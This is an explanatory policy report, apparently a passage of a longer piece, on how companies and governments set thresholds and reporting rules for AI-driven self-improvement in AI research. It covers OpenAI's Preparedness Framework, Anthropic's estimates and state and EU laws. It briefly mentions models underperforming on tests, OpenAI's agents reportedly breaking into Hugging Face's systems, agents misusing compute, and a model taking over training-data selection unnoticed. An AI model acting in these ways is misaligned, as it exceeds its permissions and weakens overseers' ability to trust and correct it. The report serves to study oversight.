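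| Training compute for each model, and how the company divides the rest | Quarterly | Helps to separate AI's contribution from that of more chips |
| Uplift, from the same questions to a random sample of staff and managers | Quarterly | Shows a change while it is happening |
| AI's part in deciding what to train and release | At each decision | Catches important decisions that are a tiny share of the work |
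| Time between successive internal models | With each new model | Shows whether the loop is getting shorter |

Reports tied to each new model would keep pace as the time between models gets shorter, which quarterly reports can't do. Surveys are less useful if they come too often, because staff get tired of answering them.

Some of this information would help competitors. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report confidentially to governments on how they divide their compute and what part AI plays in high-stakes decisions, perhaps with only industry totals made public. Toner and colleagues warn that if such reports were compulsory, companies that now share information informally might give their lawyers more control over it, and outdated rules could still require figures that no longer matter.

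*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes a regularly updated public monitoring system that would include the share of research engineering tasks AI agents can complete. The tasks would have to get harder as models improve, because Anthropic's research tests can no longer show that a model is below the level of concern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* says that companies have published measures of automation without proposing values that would trigger limits. If companies agreed on those values in advance, a rise in an indicator could prompt immediate action instead of an argument about what it means.

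## Where companies and governments have drawn a line

AI takes over research gradually, but a rule needs a definite point at which a duty begins. Companies, scientists and legislators have put that point in different places.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for dangerous capabilities, bases the threshold partly on what a model can do and partly on how fast progress is. In 2024, international scientists proposed a red line that depends on human approval. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable a model may be, whoever builds it.

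| Trigger | Example | How to check it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | OpenAI: an AI research scientist better than any human | Research tests and trials on real work | "Better" has no agreed test, or the model underperforms |
| How fast progress is | OpenAI: a new generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Dates and scores of every internal model | The evidence arrives after months of fast progress |
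| How far people are out of the loop | Scientists' red line: no self-improvement without human approval | Written permissions, time spent on review, missed defects | People approve changes they don't understand |
| How capable a model may be | Altman and Brockman: agreed limits, measured partly by text prediction | Outsiders test the model on secret text | Companies add abilities that the measure misses |

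### What a model can do

OpenAI's framework has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research, for example as a "superhuman research-scientist agent". At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

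OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported in July that none of the three new models reached High. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, found that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model released outside the company to reach that level. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and credits OpenAI for admitting it. The finding covers only released models, so an internal one may have reached High earlier. The standard of a very good engineer is also loose enough that OpenAI could have defended a date several months earlier or later.

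The Critical level is even harder to apply. An online critique, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, says that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. This is a serious problem because models already beat people at some research decisions but still fail ordinary research tasks, so a company could argue either that a model has reached the level or that it hasn't. The critique also found that self-improvement was the only tracked danger with no outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card.

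Clymer and colleagues define a more exact threshold. AI agents cross it if they can quickly (within a year, for example) improve themselves or other systems to the point where those systems could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They must be able to do this with less than 100 times the compute of a frontier training run and with help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. The compute limit is generous, since few companies could quickly obtain 50 times the compute they use now. Nobody could safely test for this ability directly, so evaluators would have to infer it from smaller experiments.

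The same paper calls its thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". Most of the safety measures it recommends take more than two years to prepare, so a company that starts preparing them only when it reaches a threshold will be late.

### How fast progress is

OpenAI's other sign of the Critical level is speed. The model must cause an improvement as large as the step from o1 to o3, two of the company's earlier reasoning models, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example). The pace must also last for several months, which guards against a lucky result. But if "several" means four, AI will have made progress that would have taken 20 months at the 2024 pace before anyone can confirm that the model has reached the Critical level.

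Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and an expected doubling is enough. OpenAI's is much higher, at five times the pace. If better algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, as Cotra assumes, they would have to improve seven times as fast to reach it (7 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 5). Researchers would need to become about seven times as productive if experiment compute grew in step with their work, and about 49 times as productive if compute got no extra boost. A company could therefore move at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, declare its own threshold met, and still be well short of OpenAI's.

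The advantage of pace triggers is that nobody has to guess in advance which research tasks matter. But OpenAI's version counts only progress that the model causes, so it is open to the same dispute over AI and computing power that followed METR's assessment. A "generation" also isn't a fixed amount of progress. A company that releases a small update every month may never appear to produce a new generation in four weeks, unless it has agreed beforehand how many points on a capability index count as one.

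### How far people are out of the loop

The 2024 red line, which Clymer and colleagues quote, is that no AI system should be able to improve itself or other systems "without explicit human approval and assistance". It comes closest to distinguishing human-directed from autonomous improvement. But the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear, so a company could comply by having one employee click a button before each training run.

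Clymer and colleagues propose a threshold based on how much a company depends on AI. A company crosses it when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity in software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. No company would test this directly, but it can be roughly calculated from uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies staff productivity. If research labour equals staff multiplied by uplift, losing half the staff halves it, and losing AI divides it by the uplift. The company therefore crosses the threshold when uplift exceeds 2. If the layoffs spared the best people and reduced output by only 40%, an uplift of about 1.67 would be enough.

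Kwa's estimate for Anthropic in July 2026 was about 2.5, with more cautious versions between 1.6 and 2. Anthropic was therefore probably close to this threshold by mid-2026, and may have passed it, while its staff still chose the goals. The paper recommends that, by the time a company reaches this threshold, it should understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models and be able to detect agents that misuse its computing power.

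The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework include a level based on a model's ability to automate AI research. A model reaches it when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers who improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. This could happen even if Google kept every researcher in place. A threshold of this kind would also not be triggered if a company removed people from the work before its models were good enough to replace them.

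Clymer and colleagues quote wording from the framework that describes a danger of misuse, in which models that speed up AI research lead to "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". Protecting models against theft is an obvious response to that danger. In September 2025 Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models at these levels, where the danger may come from the model itself.

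### How capable a model may be at all

Altman and Brockman's proposal would apply regardless of who built the model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The limits would rise as confidence in safety and human capabilities grew. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but has not said where the limit should be or what would count as passing.

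One proposed measure is perplexity, which The Next Web credits to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Here, n is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If every p is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A lower number means better prediction. Because perplexity has no pass mark, it still distinguishes between models that get full marks on ordinary benchmarks.

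A shared rule would have to specify how perplexity is measured. Suppose two models each give a long word a probability of 1/16. If one treats the word as a single token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, its perplexity is 4, although the prediction is equally good. Measuring perplexity per letter instead of per token would solve this. The test text would also have to stay secret, since a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well.

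Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most damaging, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks rather than predicting text, so a company at the limit could keep making its models better at research without lowering their perplexity. OpenAI does propose using other tests alongside perplexity.

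Perplexity would also not reflect an efficiency explosion, because a model's perplexity would stay the same if it became cheaper to run and the company ran more copies. A limit on capability would therefore need to be paired with a limit on how much automated research a company runs.

### What happened when OpenAI reached a Critical level

OpenAI has already had to apply a Critical threshold, though for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether OpenAI's agents had crossed it by breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

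OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responded after determining on 7 August that its coming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many other Astra workloads stopped until staff had moved them to more secure systems. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

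This response set back OpenAI's work, which shows that a company's own threshold can slow it down. The halt was only partial, because some Astra training and testing continued under the new controls. By September OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, and in November it released two models that it rated Critical for cybersecurity. The framework allows this because it requires a halt only until the company has specified and implemented adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself decided when it had reached the threshold and when it had done enough to continue.

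A Critical rating for self-improvement would be harder to resolve by isolating the model from the internet. Isolation makes a model less able to attack other companies, but doesn't stop it from speeding up research inside the company that built it. OpenAI would have to show that people could still oversee research at five times the 2024 pace, and it has not published a standard for that. In August it said it would revise the framework.

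Competition could weaken the line too. Fortune (2025) reported that the April 2025 version allowed OpenAI to release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Such an exception makes sense if holding back would no longer reduce the danger, but if every company had one, a release by the least careful company would allow all the others to follow.

### What the law requires inside companies

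California's SB 53 was the first American state law on frontier AI safety. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that it covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations. Those with large revenues must also publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and send summaries of their assessments of that risk to the state, normally every three months.

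California's law defines catastrophic risk by its results, such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in one incident, and sets no threshold for self-improvement. A fivefold acceleration of research would therefore count only if the company thought it could lead to such harm. The state can fine companies that break their own frameworks, which gives voluntary thresholds some legal force, but companies write these frameworks and can change them if they publish their reasons.

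The document a promise appears in can also affect whether it is enforceable. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets the laws in California and Europe. The company described its Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. If the promise to halt at Critical is one of those practices, California may have no power to enforce it.

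New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Like SB 53, the RAISE Act relies mainly on companies publishing and following their own frameworks. It requires them to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

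Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce its law. Illinois has gone further. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent safety audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. But the audits don't begin until January 2028, according to METR (2026). If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about twelvefold between December 2026 and then.

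The main duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to models that a company puts on the European market. One of the Act's recitals excludes a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service. It is debatable whether a model used to build the next product counts as essential. The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show compliance, has a wider scope because it calls for assessing serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development.

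The rules might still not cover some incidents inside a company. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the Act's definition of a serious incident fits AI products better than the models behind them, and that companies might not have to report a case without physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines partly close this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition. A model that took over the selection of training data unnoticed might go unreported, because that would be neither a breach nor an accident.

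Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for internal research or don't specify which indicators companies must report. A company could file a careful risk summary every three months without disclosing its uplift, its pace of progress or AI's part in choosing what to train. They propose standard reports to governments and auditors, and possibly independent tests before a company uses a model internally. They also suggest placing supervisors inside some companies, as American regulators already do at nuclear plants and large banks. Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-wrote the paper, so people inside the companies are also asking for closer scrutiny.

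### Calls to limit or ban self-improvement

Pressure for stronger rules grew in September 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that Pachocki hoped for a slowdown even as OpenAI described how much AI was speeding up its work. On 24 September the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, welcomed world leaders' calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination to rein in the race to superintelligence, but asked for practical solutions.

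Four days later, several heads of state published a joint call for control of frontier models. Brakel (2026) gave the institute's reply in *We must pressure AI companies*. He endorsed a demand by Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, that countries press companies to immediately limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) until research has made it safe. Brakel also wanted investment in hardware that could verify a future agreement between China and the United States, and warned governments not to shield AI companies from liability in return for their cooperation.

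The statement doesn't say which uses of AI a company should limit. A limit on RSI in Ord's broad sense would cover the coding agents that engineers use every day, while a limit on RSI in Anthropic's narrow sense would cover nothing Anthropic says it does now.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Neither ban has become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that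 the federal government has actively opposed even state attempts to regulate frontier AI.

### The objections

The Reason article argues that the Sanders bill would cover AI systems people already use. Casar's narrower ban could have the same problem, because AI companies already use AI to build better AI in much of their routine work. A ban on autonomous improvement alone would spare that work, but it would have to specify what the person approving a change must understand and how long the review must take. Chan and colleagues would reserve the strongest reporting and auditing duties for companies at the frontier of automated research or past some threshold of ability, which would at least spare ordinary software firms those duties.

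The harder objection is that rivals might not stop. A company or country that slows down alone may only lose its lead, which is why OpenAI wants shared limits and Brakel wants a way to verify them. Self-improvement is harder to verify than a large training run. Inspectors can look for a data centre that devotes most of its chips to one run, but agents doing AI research use the same kinds of chips and programs as agents serving customers. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to see what the agents were working on, which companies and states will be reluctant to allow. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check, but it would miss improvements to existing models.

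Governments could also abuse the power to stop research. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except a favoured one. That would concentrate power in the way many supporters of restrictions want to prevent, particularly if the government used the favoured company's models itself. Publishing the criteria in advance and applying them to government projects would reduce the danger. But the evidence for a halt may be too sensitive to publish, as much of METR's evidence about Anthropic was. A company ordered to stop would then find it hard to show that officials had singled it out.
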